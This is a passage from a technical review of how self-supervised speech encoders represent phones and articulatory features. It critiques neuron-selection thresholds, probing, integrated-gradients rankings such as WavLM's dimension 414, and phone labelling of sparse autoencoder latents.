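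Lin, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Speaker Information in Feed-Forward Layers of Self-Supervised Speech Transformers*, replaced the phone labels with clusters. They ran k-means, which sorts vectors into a chosen number of groups by similarity, on the output of MelHuBERT's ninth layer. With three clusters, the first contained mostly vowels, the second vowels and voiced consonants, and the third mainly voiced and voiceless consonants. The clusters follow the same order as the 2024 map, from vowels to voiceless consonants, but their boundaries don't match the three classes. Both studies also used the same model, so this result only weakly confirms the map.

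Lin, Cheng and colleagues kept neurons that were active on more than 1% of the frames in exactly one cluster. They did not use an 80% rule, so a single common phone can be enough. If [s] makes up 10% of a cluster's frames and a neuron is active on 30% of those, it is active on 3% of the whole cluster and passes the 1% threshold. The same neuron would fail with the 2024 phone classes, because [s] is only one of nine voiceless consonants. Two neurons with the same kind of label in the two studies may therefore respond to different things, one to a whole class and the other to one sound.

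The study was mainly about speakers, so the researchers also included neurons that distinguish groups of voices. The two kinds together averaged 867 neurons per layer (28%) in MelHuBERT and 780 (25%) in wav2vec 2.0. The researchers reused the cluster labels from MelHuBERT for wav2vec 2.0.

The method found fewer neurons as the number of clusters increased. With 39 or 100 clusters, it found few outside the first and last layers. Lin, Cheng and colleagues plotted this for the speaker neurons, which had to pass the 1% bar in every phonetic cluster, but they consider it an inherent problem of the 2024 method. The exclusion rule has a similar effect on phone neurons. If a neuron for [p] has a 5% chance of also passing the bar for each other class, it is kept 90% of the time when there are two other classes (0.95²), but only 14% of the time when there are 38 (0.95³⁸). A small number of phone-specific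 neurons might therefore only reflect how many phones are on the list.

### What the 1% and 80% thresholds let through

The 1% bar compares a neuron's rate with the average neuron's rate for the same phone. It doesn't compare it with the neuron's own rate for other phones, which is why neuron 5 in the example is in all three sets. The exclusion rule removes neurons like that, but it only considers which side of 1% each rate is on. Take two neurons, with each phone as its own class:

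| | Rate for [p] | Highest rate for any other phone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1.1% | 0.9% | [p] neuron |
| Neuron B | 60% | 1.2%, for [b] | dropped |

Neuron B is a much better detector of [p] than neuron A. A score based on the margin between the highest and second-highest rates would be 58.8 points for B and 0.2 for A.

Some evidence that the choice of score matters comes from work on emotions rather than phones. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026), in *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, selected neurons in several ways from the part of the model that generates text, then switched them off. In Qwen2.5-Omni, switching off the neurons most often active for an emotion lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points for that emotion and by 7.3 for the others, so the damage was not specific. When they chose neurons by the margin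 instead, accuracy fell by 13.5 points for the chosen emotion and rose by 1.8 for the others. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) uses the margin by default for this reason. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), which studies a model for images and text, however, counts how often a neuron is among the most active in its layer, ignoring the size of the activation. It combines this count with three other scores because each is meant to capture a different way a neuron may be sensitive to an emotion.

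A low threshold also makes the sets sensitive to small alignment errors. Suppose [t] lasts five frames on average, one [t] in ten follows an [s], and the program starts each [t] one frame too early. In 100 examples of [t], 10 of the 500 frames are actually [s]. A neuron that is always active for [s] and never for [t] would be active in 2% of the frames labeled [t], which is enough to put it in the set for [t]. If each phone is its own class, the neuron would no longer count as specific to [s]. Attention could have the same effect even with correct labels, by carrying information about the [s] into the next frames.

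The sets for rare phones such as [ʒ] are likely to contain more neurons that don't belong there, because each neuron's rate is estimated from fewer frames. For example, a neuron with a true rate of 0.8% should fail the test, but it passes by chance about 1% of the time when a phone has 10,000 independent frames and about 18% of the time when it has 1,000. The real error rate would be higher because neighbouring frames resemble each other.

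The 80% rule sets how broad a unit has to be. If the threshold were 50%, a neuron for fricatives would count as a neuron for voiceless consonants, because five of the nine voiceless consonants are fricatives but only four of the fifteen voiced ones are. At 80% it belongs to neither voicing class. Lowering the threshold would add some neurons but could exclude others, because a second class could qualify more easily. Neither study reports how its counts change with other values for these two thresholds.

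### Why units for voicing, nasality and place disappear

The exclusion rule affects articulatory features more. The table below shows what would happen to some ideal units, each active for every phone of one kind and for nothing else. Each number is how many phones in that class activate the unit.

| Unit for | Vowels (12 of 15 needed) | Voiced consonants (12 of 15 needed) | Voiceless consonants (8 of 9 needed) | Result with three classes |
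|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vowels | 15 | 0 | 0 | kept |
| Voicelessness | 0 | 0 | 9 | kept |
| Voicing | 15 | 15 | 0 | dropped, as two classes qualify |
| Nasality | 0 | 3 | 0 | no class qualifies |
| Bilabial place | 0 | 2 | 1 | no class qualifies |
| [p] | 0 | 0 | 1 | no class qualifies |

With each phone as its own class, only the unit for [p] remains, because each of the others is shared by several phones. Perfect units for voicing, nasality and bilabial place are therefore missing from the property neurons under both groupings. Nagamine and colleagues found nodes selective for particular places in their phoneme recogniser, so MelHuBERT could realistically have such units too. Their absence from the property neurons would not be evidence that it lacks them.

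One alternative is to keep neurons that respond to several classes and measure the overlap. Kawamura, Niizumi and Ono (2026) did this in *What Do Neurons Listen To?*, using a general audio model with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. They calculated the entropy of each neuron's activation rates across classes, which is low when a few classes account for most of the activity, and selected neurons from the lowest 1% or 2%. One neuron could belong to several classes. In recordings of acted emotions, anger and happiness shared 22 neurons. Kawamura and colleagues suggest that these neurons reflect arousal, which is high in both emotions and was not one of the labels. Neurons shared by [p], [b] and [m] could similarly reveal a bilabial unit.

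Selecting units by low entropy would still miss those that respond to voicing. A unit equally active for three of the 39 phones has an entropy of ln 3, or 1.1, far below the maximum of ln 39, or 3.7. A voicing unit equally active for 30 phones has an entropy of 3.4, so it would look almost unselective. Zhao and colleagues also found that neurons chosen by entropy did not reliably have effects specific to one emotion.

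The activation patterns from 2024 already contain much of the data needed for such a search, because Lin and colleagues applied the exclusion rule only afterwards. The nasals could be close together on their map because some neurons are in the sets for [m], [n] and [ŋ] and in few others. Or [m] could share some neurons with [n], and [n] share different ones with [ŋ], without any neuron for nasality itself. Listing the phones that activate each neuron, along with the activation rates, would distinguish these two explanations.

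## Classifiers that read phonetic features from a few dimensions

A probe is a classifier trained on the encoder's vectors. It can combine many dimensions, so researchers don't need a rule for when a single neuron counts as active. They can also estimate how many dimensions the probe needs to detect an articulatory feature, such as nasality, by giving it fewer and fewer of them.

### What a probe can and cannot show

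A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the speech recogniser uses it. Suppose the last block of a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 encoded voicing in a dimension that the output layer multiplies by zero. A probe could read voicing from that dimension perfectly, yet removing the dimension would leave every transcript unchanged.

A probe for one property may also rely on another that occurs with it. English nasals are voiced, so a nasality probe can rule out [s] and [t] from voicing alone. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) lists such correlations as one of two weaknesses of probing. The other is that the scores of different probes don't show how much each property contributes to the vector. The paper proposes instead to predict the vector from known properties of the speech, such as its acoustics, its phones and the speaker.

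Accuracy can be misleading for rare sounds. If 10% of frames are nasal, a probe that labels every frame as non-nasal is 90% accurate. Many studies therefore report the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R), which is 0 for such a probe. Precision, P, is the share of the probe's nasal labels that are correct, and recall, R, is the share of nasal frames that the probe labels as nasal.

### Voicing, place and manner across the layers

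*Domain-Informed Probing of wav2vec 2.0 Embeddings for Phonetic Features* (English, Kelleher and Carson-Berndsen, 2022) trained 12 probes, one per layer, to predict phone labels. The researchers averaged the frames of each phone in the TIMIT training recordings, which gave 175,232 vectors, and kept 43,808 of them for testing. When scoring place or manner, they counted a wrong phone as correct if it had the right place or manner. Both scores were high around layer 7 and lower in the last layers.

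The probe's mistakes also changed with depth. TIMIT labels the silence before a stop separately from the burst that follows. In the lowest layer, the probe tended to confuse these silences with each other, as expected, because they sound alike. By layer 12, each silence was closest to its own stop, so the vector for the silence before [k] must have included information from neighbouring frames.

A year later, English, Kelleher and Carson-Berndsen (2023), in *Discovering Phonetic Feature Event Patterns in Transformer Embeddings*, trained separate yes/no probes for voicing, frication (the hiss of a fricative) and nasality. They trained one probe per feature on the output of the convolutional layers and of each of the 12 blocks, for a total of 39. They used phone averages for training but tested on 258,040 single frames. Accuracy was highest at layer 8 for voicing and nasality and at layer 6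 for frication. The training did not prevent two probes from detecting their features in the same frame, but at layer 9 the nasality and frication probes did so only 12 times in the test recordings.

As a control, both studies replaced the vectors with random numbers from the same range, and the probes failed. This shows that the probes relied on more than chance patterns in the labels. Measuring what training contributed would require probing an untrained encoder, which neither study did. The model had also been fine-tuned on 960 hours of transcribed speech, so the results apply to a speech recogniser rather than a model that learned from audio alone.

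A probe's high accuracy on phones doesn't guarantee that the vectors reflect articulatory classes. In *Phonemic competition in end-to-end ASR models*, ten Bosch, Bentum and Boves (2023) probed a 24-block wav2vec 2.0 that they had fine-tuned to transcribe Dutch phones. Accuracy rose from 83% at layer 1 to 98% at layer 24, though the 98% is somewhat circular because they took the correct labels from the fine-tuned model's own output. The change in the probe's second choices is more informative. In the higher layers, the second choice was less often from the same class as the first, so [p] was less likely to have another stop as runner-up. By the last layer, the model may separate [p] from [b] without keeping them close as bilabial stops.

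### What training adds

Martin, Gauthier and colleagues (2023), in *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information*, included the missing untrained model. They compared three versions of HuBERT: one trained on speech, one trained on other audio, and one with random weights. The test used the stops in words like "peak", "speak" and "beak". The unaspirated stop in "speak" sounds much like the one in "beak", although it belongs to /p/, like the one in "peak":

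| Probe | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phonetic | "peak" | "speak", "beak" |
| Phonemic | "peak", "speak" | "beak" |

The phonemic probe could have succeeded just by detecting the [s] in "speak". Martin and colleagues therefore added a third group of other sounds that also follow [s] and precede a vowel, and the probe had to tell all three groups apart.

With the full vectors, both trained versions scored close to the maximum, including the one not trained on speech. The untrained version scored lower, but above chance. The researchers then reduced the vectors to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most. With 16 components, the speech-trained HuBERT did better than the other two, though no longer perfectly. It therefore keeps a good deal of information about aspiration and phonemes in 16 directions, each a mixture of all 768 dimensions. The researchers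 chose 16 from the powers of two, not as a minimum, but because it was enough to distinguish vowels from consonants and not enough to identify sounds several positions away. All the words came from one speaker, and more speakers might require more directions.

Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 from scratch and probed every block at many points during training, using TIMIT with 38 phoneme classes. After 100 updates, probes on the best layer of each model classified phonemes with an F1 of about 0.18. By the end of training, this had risen to 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.83 for wav2vec 2.0. Probes could already find the boundaries between phones after 100 updates, with an F1 of at least 0.65. Boundaries are abrupt changes in the sound, which a nearly untrained network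 passes on, but most of the information about which phone is present became decodable only through training.

HuBERT's best layer for identifying phonemes moved from 5 to 9 between its two training stages, even when Tanibata and colleagues compared the stages after the same number of updates. A probe without a hidden layer gave the same best layers, so the shift doesn't depend on the probe's complexity. The best layer therefore depends partly on the training targets. The researchers did not probe voicing or place, but they grouped the phoneme scores by manner. At the end of HuBERT's training, nasals (0.82) and fricatives (0.81) were the easiest to identify and stops (0.71) the hardest.

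### Compensation for the [m] in "clea[m] pan"

English speakers often pronounce the /n/ in "clean pan" as [m], because their lips are already closing for the [p]. Linguists call this place assimilation. If a recogniser still writes "clean", it has used the context to compensate for the change. Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues tested this in *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (2024), using a fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 and recordings of 16 target words such as "clean" and "wet".

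The model wrote the intended consonant more often when the next sound could explain the change, as in "clea[m] pan", than when it couldn't, as in "clea[m] spoon". It still wrote the intended consonant 40% of the time in cases like "clea[m] spoon", perhaps because "cleam" is not a word. It did so much less often when the changed form was another real word, as in "a quick ru[m] picks you up". Adding a preceding sentence about starting the day with a burst of activity, which made "run" more likely, had no effect.

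Pouw and colleagues then trained probes to distinguish /n/ from /m/ in ordinary TIMIT speech, using 3,325 frames of each, and applied them to the altered consonants. When the model wrote "clean", the probes classified the sound as [m] in the early and middle layers and as /n/ in the last ones. When it wrote "cleam", they classified it as [m] throughout. A unit that follows the phone [m] would therefore be active in both cases, while a unit for the phoneme /m/ should be inactive when the model compensates. The design separates phones from phonemes because, as with probes on speech that has masked segments, the phoneme can't be identified from the sound alone.

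These probes show only what is decodable, so the researchers also intervened in the network. The model had transcribed "thi[m] packet" with "thin" but "thi[m] leaflet" with "thim". They ran "leaflet" again while replacing the output of one feed-forward network with its output from the "packet" run:

1. In blocks 1 to 5, replacing the output on the seven frames around the [l] of "leaflet" with that for the [p] of "packet" changed "thim" to "thin".
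2. Replacing it on only one of those frames did not work, and replacing it on the whole word had no greater effect than on the seven frames.
3. From block 6 on, the change worked only at "thi[m]" itself, which suggests that the information about the next sound had already arrived there.

The feed-forward results were similar for several other word pairs. Unlike a probe, these replacements provide evidence that the model uses the identity of the following phone. However, each replacement changed all 768 numbers that the feed-forward network adds to the vector, so the results don't show how many units carry the information.

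### Ranking the dimensions of WavLM

Sivalingam and Thayasivam (2025), in *Dimension 414 and Minimal Embedding Dimensions for Phonetic Feature Encoding in WavLM*, looked for the smallest set of dimensions a probe needs to detect phonetic features. They applied the 2023 design of English and colleagues to WavLM Base, with 39 probes for voicing, frication and nasality across 13 layers. Each probe had one hidden layer of 200 units.

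They used far less data, with 4,018 phone averages from TIMIT for training and 560 frames for testing. At 20 milliseconds per frame, the test set is about 11 seconds of speech. If 10% of the frames are nasal, missing one [m] that lasts three frames would lower the recall for nasality by about 5 percentage points.

To rank the 768 dimensions, Sivalingam and Thayasivam used Integrated Gradients (IG), a method for dividing up a classifier's output among its inputs. It compares the vector x with a baseline vector z, and gives dimension i the score

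IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − zᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(z + α(x − z)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

where F is the probe's output. In words, one moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real vector, measures at every point how strongly the output responds to a small change in dimension i, and averages these slopes. The score is that average multiplied by the distance that dimension i has travelled. The scores of all the dimensions add up to F(x) − F(z), so each is a share of the difference between the two outputs.

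Sivalingam and Thayasivam used a vector of zeros as the baseline. They averaged each dimension's signed scores over the test frames and ranked the dimensions by the absolute value of the average.

### Where the curve bends

They then tested each probe with only its top-ranked dimensions and masked the rest. To choose the number to keep, k, they looked for the "elbow", the point where adding more dimensions stops helping much:

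1. Plot the F1 score against k and smooth the curve.
2. Draw a straight line between the two ends of the curve and find the point furthest from it.
3. Separately, split the curve where two straight lines fit it best.
4. Of these two candidates, take the one whose F1 is closer to that of all 768 dimensions.

F1 rose steeply as the first dimensions were added and then levelled off. The number of dimensions needed varied between layers and between the three articulatory features. Sivalingam and Thayasivam plotted these curves but did not state how many dimensions were needed in each case.

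An elbow also isn't evidence that a few dimensions hold most of the information. Take again the imaginary encoder whose 768 dimensions are each higher during [p] by a tenth of a standard deviation. An ideal classifier that used more and more of them would have these accuracies:

| Dimensions | 10 | 100 | 250 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 69% | 79% | 92% |

This curve also has an elbow, even though no dimension is special. The point furthest from the straight line is at about 250 dimensions, where accuracy is still 13 percentage points below the maximum. A stricter rule would take the smallest k that scores within, say, one point of the full score on recordings not used for the ranking. In this study, the IG ranking came from the test set.

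### How a zero baseline rewards large values

Dimension 414 ranked first in 38 of the 39 probes and second in the other. Sivalingam and Thayasivam concluded that it is central to how WavLM represents phonetic information. But integrated gradients with a zero baseline can also give a dimension a high score simply because its values are large.

Consider a probe for voicing with two dimensions, A and B, and the output

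F = 0.1 × A + 2 × B − 5

where a positive result means "voiced". A is always 50. B is 1 on voiced frames and −1 on voiceless ones, so the output is 2 or −2 and the probe is always right. All the information is in B. For a linear probe like this one, the IG score is the weight multiplied by the distance from the baseline:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Score on voiced frames, zero baseline | 5 | 2 |
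| Score on voiceless frames, zero baseline | 5 | −2 |
| Average with equal numbers of each | 5 | 0 |
| Score on voiced frames, average vector as baseline | 0 | 2 |
| Score on voiceless frames, average vector as baseline | 0 | −2 |

With a zero baseline, A ranks first because its value is far from zero, even though that value never changes. B accounts for all the changes in the output, but its average score is 0 because its positive and negative scores cancel out. Using the average vector (A = 50, B = 0) as the baseline and averaging the absolute scores would correct the ranking, giving A a score of 0 and B a score of 2.

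In a linear probe with a zero baseline, a dimension's average score is its weight times its average value. The WavLM probes had a hidden layer, so this holds only approximately for them, but the same bias is likely.

Masking can lead to the same mistake by making A seem indispensable. If A is set to zero, the output becomes −3 for voiced frames and −7 for voiceless ones, so the probe classifies every frame as voiceless. But a probe retrained on B alone would classify every frame correctly, and so would the original probe if A were fixed at 50.

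### Phonetic unit or outlier dimension

Dimension 414 had positive scores for voicing and negative scores for frication and nasality. A simple voicing unit should have a positive score for nasality too, since nasals are voiced. The scores would fit a unit for vowels, which are voiced and, in English, not usually nasal. They would also fit a large, nearly constant dimension, which a probe can use as a fixed offset. Most speech sounds are voiced and only a minority are fricatives or nasals, so an offset towards "yes" for voicing and "no" for the other two would help the probe.

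Large, nearly constant dimensions are common in Transformers. In language models, *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) reports that a few "rogue dimensions" dominate the measured similarity between any two vectors. Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025), in *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, found the same kind of outlier in XLSR-53, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0. At layer 12, one of its 1,024 dimensions averaged 90, while the next highest averaged 15 and the median was 0.9. Every block except the last had a clear outlier. Each block adds its output to the vector it receives, so a large value can persist from block to block. This would explain why the same dimension ranks first throughout WavLM.

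Sivalingam and Thayasivam did not report typical values for dimension 414, so it is unclear whether it is that large. *InsideSSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) measured how evenly the vectors of several encoders spread over different directions, on a scale from 0 (all in one direction) to 1 (perfectly even). Most of the models, including WavLM, went from about 0.82 in the early layers to 0.75 in the last. These scores rule out a dimension far larger than all the others combined, but not a large outlier. By the paper's formula, a seven-second recording could score 0.75 even if one dimension accounted for about 36% of the vectors' total squared length, compared with 0.13% for the average dimension.

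An outlier dimension can still carry information. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on five yes/no tasks, then tried to solve each task with a threshold on the dimension that varied most. Using only that dimension reduced GPT-2's performance by just 2.9% on average, but BERT's by 16.3%. Dimension 414 could similarly be both unusually large and useful for detecting vowels.

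Sivalingam and Thayasivam also compared dimension 414 with 88 standard acoustic measurements and found several strong correlations with the formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that distinguish vowels. At layer 12, for example, the dimension was lower in recordings with stronger formants. However, they averaged both the vectors and the measurements over whole utterances, which removes most of the differences between phones and leaves differences between speakers and recordings. Janse van Rensburg, Kamper and van Niekerk (2026) found that the main direction of variation in utterance-averaged WavLM vectors reflects the speaker's pitch and gender. The correlations with dimension 414 could therefore come from the voice rather than from any phone. Sivalingam and Thayasivam also did not report how many of the other 767 dimensions correlated as strongly.

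### Tests that would settle it

The simplest test would be to plot the values of dimension 414 for each phone. If they are high for vowels and low for [s] and [m], it carries phonetic information. If they are about the same for all phones, it doesn't. Three further tests would help to separate the two explanations:

| Test | If 414 is a phonetic unit | If 414 is merely large |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on 414 alone | better than chance | no better than chance |
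| Fix 414 at its average and keep the other 767 | F1 may fall | F1 stays the same |
| Use the average vector as the IG baseline | 414 can stay near the top | 414 drops down the ranking |

In the second test, F1 might stay the same even for a phonetic unit if other dimensions duplicate it. Sivalingam and Thayasivam did not remove the dimension by itself, and they left other baselines and random seeds for future work. Different probe seeds are unlikely to change which dimension ranks first, since almost all of the 39 separately trained probes already rank the same one first. Different seeds could easily change the lower ranks, and therefore which dimensions are in each "minimal" subset. A separately trained WavLM might have no special dimension at position 414, because the numbering is arbitrary.

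The claim that a small subset is enough should be tested against random subsets of the same size. If 50 randomly chosen dimensions gave nearly the same F1 as the top 50, the information would be spread widely and the ranking would matter little. Both this comparison and the tests in the table change only the probe's input, so they can't show whether WavLM itself relies on dimension 414. Switching off that dimension inside the encoder would show this, but the result would also depend on the replacement value. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (2025) cites earlier work on language models in which removing extreme values could make the model fail, while replacing them with their average could preserve its performance.

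## Sparse autoencoders trained on speech encoders

Because a single dimension or neuron may respond to several sounds, researchers have also trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on speech encoders. They study the resulting latents much as they study neurons, by listening to the audio that activates them or comparing the frames where they are active with phone labels.

### The training objective

An SAE turns a frame's vector x into a list of activations f, one for each latent, and then rebuilds the vector from them:

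f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)
x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction, so the rebuilt vector x̂ is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a constant. The function σ sets most activations to zero. In the simplest version, training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, which increases with the latents' activations, so a larger λ leaves fewer latents active. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty and instead keeps the k largest activations on each frame. BatchTopK keeps the k × n largest activations across a batch of n frames, so some frames can have more than k active latents and others fewer.

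Suppose three phones share two dimensions, A and B. [m] raises A, [s] raises B, and [k] raises both. An SAE with three latents can separate them:

| | [m] | [s] | [k] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dimension B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Latent 1: max(0, A − B) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Latent 2: max(0, B − A) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Latent 3: max(0, A + B − 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each latent responds to only one phone, while each dimension responds to two. Two latents that copied A and B could also rebuild all three vectors, but both would be active during [k]. Training favours adding the third latent because fewer latents are then active at once.

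The L1 penalty can also hide articulatory features. Suppose A is a perfect unit for bilabial place and B a perfect unit for nasality. [p] raises A, [n] raises B and [m] raises both, so the numbers in the table stay the same. If the two directions have length 1 and are at right angles, reconstructing [m] from both adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the L1 penalty, while using a single latent that points halfway between them adds √2, or about 1.4. The SAE again learns one latent per phone, even though the encoder has one unit per articulatory feature. A small dictionary has the opposite effect, because it has too few entries to give every combination its own. If a large SAE has no latent for nasality, this is therefore weak evidence that the encoder has no unit for it.

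### Listening to latents in Whisper

In *Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, Reid trained SAEs on the output of the last two blocks of Whisper tiny and published six example latents. Sadov trained several more SAEs on Whisper tiny and on the largest model, Whisper large-v3. Both identified the latents by listening to the clips that activated them most strongly.

| What the latent seems to follow | Reid, Whisper tiny | Sadov, Whisper tiny | Sadov, Whisper large-v3 |
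|---|---|---|---|
| One sound | "r", "n", "p", "l", "I" as in "time" | "m", "w", "r", "a", "i" | "s", "I" |
| Similar sounds | | "ch/sh", "p/b" | "t/d" |
| Sequence or word | "an/in/on" | | "you" |
| Boundary or pause | | boundary between words | start of speech after silence, pause where a comma would go |
| Noise | | microphone or mouth noise | noise at the start of a recording |

The "ch/sh" latent comes from an SAE with 200 latents, fewer than the 384 dimensions of Whisper tiny's vectors. Sadov suspected that 200 were too few to give each sound its own latent. But the "p/b" latent comes from an SAE with over 5,000 latents and the "t/d" latent from one with over 36,000, so a larger SAE doesn't always separate similar sounds.

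The two sounds in each pair share place and manner of articulation but differ in voicing, so the latents could represent the articulatory classes of bilabial and alveolar stops. Each latent could instead represent a single phone that English spells in two ways. English "b" often lacks voicing, which makes it very similar to the [p] in "spin". If the "p/b" latent were active in "spin" and "bin" but not in "pin", it would represent one phone. Neither Reid nor Sadov reported this comparison.

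Reid's "an/in/on" latent seems to activate only when a vowel is followed by [n]. Such sequences can have their own latents partly because a single frame's vector also contains information about the neighbouring phones. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) describes this for the large versions of wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, which represent the previous, current and next phone in separate sets of directions. If Whisper does something similar, a frame of [n] after a vowel combines a direction for "[n] now" with one for "vowel before". An SAE can reduce its total activity by giving a common combination its own latent, as it did for bilabial and nasal in the example.

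The dictionary also depends on the training audio. Sadov trained one SAE on AudioSet, a collection of general sounds, and found latents for keyboard clacking and for coughing, laughter and sneezing. Another latent was active for bleating animals, human laughter and bird calls, which sound somewhat alike but come from different sources. Many latents in Sadov's TopK SAE for Whisper tiny were dead (never active), so a dictionary's nominal size can overstate how many units it provides.

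### Affricates and stops in HuBERT-large

Parra (2025), in *Interpretable Sparse Features for Probing Self-Supervised Speech Models*, used the phonetic labels in TIMIT instead of listening. The encoder was HuBERT-large, fine-tuned on transcribed speech. Parra trained an SAE with 4,096 latents and an L1 penalty on the 1,024-dimensional output of the last block's feed-forward network, using 762,438 frames (about four hours of audio) and aiming for about 3% of the latents, or 123, to be active on each frame.

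Parra then ranked the latents by how much their activation varied and averaged the activations of the top ones over each class of sounds. Four were selective for affricates, such as [tʃ] and [dʒ]. Some others were more active for stops than for vowels. Three were active for every class, which Parra interprets as polysemanticity, but they could also be responding to a property all speech shares, such as loudness.

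Class averages can't show whether an affricate latent responds to both [tʃ] and [dʒ] or to only one. It could even respond to an acoustic event, the release of blocked air into a hiss, which also occurs in "cats", where [t] and [s] are separate phones.

Ranking by variance favours latents that are active often. A latent with an activation of 1 on 30% of frames and 0 on the rest has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If it is active on only 1% of frames, the variance is about 0.01, and its activations would have to be 4.6 times as strong to reach 0.21. Latents for single uncommon phones would seldom rank near the top. The latents that Parra examined may therefore be broader than most of the 4,096.

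### Phone labels for 6,144 latents

Aparin and colleagues trained a separate SAE on each of the 12 blocks of HuBERT-base and of Whisper-small. Each SAE has 6,144 latents, eight for every dimension of its input, and uses BatchTopK with k = 50. The training data was about 2,800 hours of audio, with roughly 40% of the frames speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds. The SAE reconstructions preserved almost everything that Whisper-small needs to transcribe clean speech. When the researchers substituted them for the original vectors, the model's word error rate on clean audiobook speech rose only from 5.1% to 5.2%.

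They tested the latents of layer 12 against phone labels:

1. Use forced alignment to label the frames of 1,000 recordings from LibriTTS, a corpus of English audiobook speech.
2. Find the frames on which each latent is active. If one phone fills more than half of them, give the latent that phone's label.
3. On a test set of 1,000 LibriTTS recordings, count a frame as correct if at least one active latent has the right label.

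Accuracy was 0.92 for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT. These numbers are hard to compare with a classifier's accuracy, because a classifier predicts one phone per frame, while this measure counts every active labeled latent as a guess and does not penalize wrong guesses.

The invented cases below show how much that helps. In the middle column, the labels are random picks from a list of 39 phones. In the last column, each latent's label is correct on 51% of the latent's active frames, barely enough to justify the label. Both columns assume that errors are independent across latents.

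| Labelled latents active on a frame | Accuracy with random labels | Accuracy if each is right 51% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 51% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% |
| 4 | 10% | 94% |
| 10 | 23% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 73% | almost 100% |

Three or four barely adequate latents per frame would reach scores like the published ones. Real latents would often be wrong on the same frames, for example near the boundary between two phones, so reaching those scores might take more than three or four. An average frame has about 50 active latents, so there may well be more, though some of the 50 have no label.

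A frame of [m] might activate three latents labeled [n] and one each labeled [b], [ŋ] and [m]. The frame would count as correct, although [n] would be the most common label among those latents.

The labels do contain information. A latent whose active frames are mostly [m] is far from random, since [m] makes up only a few per cent of English speech. The high scores suggest that most frames activate at least one latent that responds mostly to the correct phone. They don't show that anyone could identify the phone from the active latents without already knowing it.

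Aparin and colleagues give no chance baseline in the paper or its appendix. They also don't report how many latents received each phone's label, which would help show how many units represent a phone. Their published code omits the probing tools and lists no function for labelling phones. But they released the trained SAEs, so others could count the labels, or shuffle them among the latents and rescore the frames to estimate a chance baseline. A stricter test would let only the most active labelled latent name the phone.

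### What a phone label can hide

The 50% rule can give a misleading label to a latent for an articulatory feature, or no label at all. Suppose 60% of nasal consonant frames are [n], 30% are [m] and 10% are [ŋ]:

| Latent active for | Most common phone on its active frames | Label |
|---|---|---|
| All nasal consonants | [n], 60% | [n] |
| All voiced sounds | a vowel, perhaps 10% | none |
| [p] and [b] equally | each 50% | none |
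| One [m] in fifty and nothing else | [m], 100% | [m] |

A latent that detected nasality perfectly would thus be labeled [n], while one that detected voicing perfectly would get no label. A latent like Sadov's "p/b" latent would also get no label if the two sounds were equally common. As with the property neurons in MelHuBERT, we can't tell from the results whether the dictionary contains latents for articulatory features.

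The last row shows a different problem. The rule measures how pure a latent's active frames are, but not how many of the phone's frames it covers. Aparin and colleagues found latents with incomplete coverage when they compared the activations of 1,000 latents from each model with the brain signals of people listening to an audiobook. About 1.5% of HuBERT's latents and 1% of Whisper's correlated with the signal from one electrode. Many of these were active mostly on a particular vowel, but not every time it occurred. Such a latent may represent the vowel only in certain contexts or voices, in which case it would take several latents to cover the whole phone.

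Some latents respond to events that have no phone label. In layer 11 of HuBERT, Aparin and colleagues found one latent for the start of speech and another for the end. They also found latents for laughter, sighing and sneezing in both models. One latent in layer 4 of HuBERT detected whispering with an F1 of 0.6. Whispered speech has no vocal cord vibration, so if this latent is also active for ordinary voiceless sounds such as [s], it may be closer to a voicelessness latent than to one for a way of speaking.

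### How many latents carry information about a phone

Aparin and colleagues also tested how few latents are enough to recognise a vowel. They trained classifiers to distinguish one vowel letter from the others in recordings of five speakers saying the names of English letters. In layer 9 of HuBERT, the one or two highest-ranked latents were enough for high accuracy. One or two of HuBERT's original dimensions were also enough, so this test shows no advantage for the SAE. Spoken letters are much easier to tell apart than vowels in running speech, and the names of "A" and "I" are diphthongs. Erasing the letter "A" took over a thousand latents, so many latents besides the top one or two must carry some of the same information.

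Phone error rates give a better idea of what a sparse code keeps in running speech. Peng, Chen and Hain (2026), in *Difference in Task Performance on Sparse Speech Representations*, trained TopK SAEs on 360 hours of LibriSpeech, using vectors from WavLM, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0. They varied the number of latents from 1,536 to 4,608 and k from 32 to 256, then trained phone recognisers on the latents. With 4,608 latents, the phone error rates on development data were:

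| Active latents per frame (k) | WavLM | HuBERT |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6.5% | 11.4% |
| 64 | 5.2% | 8.4% |
| 128 | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| 256 | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| Original vectors (calculated from the relative changes) | 5.2% | 6.2% |

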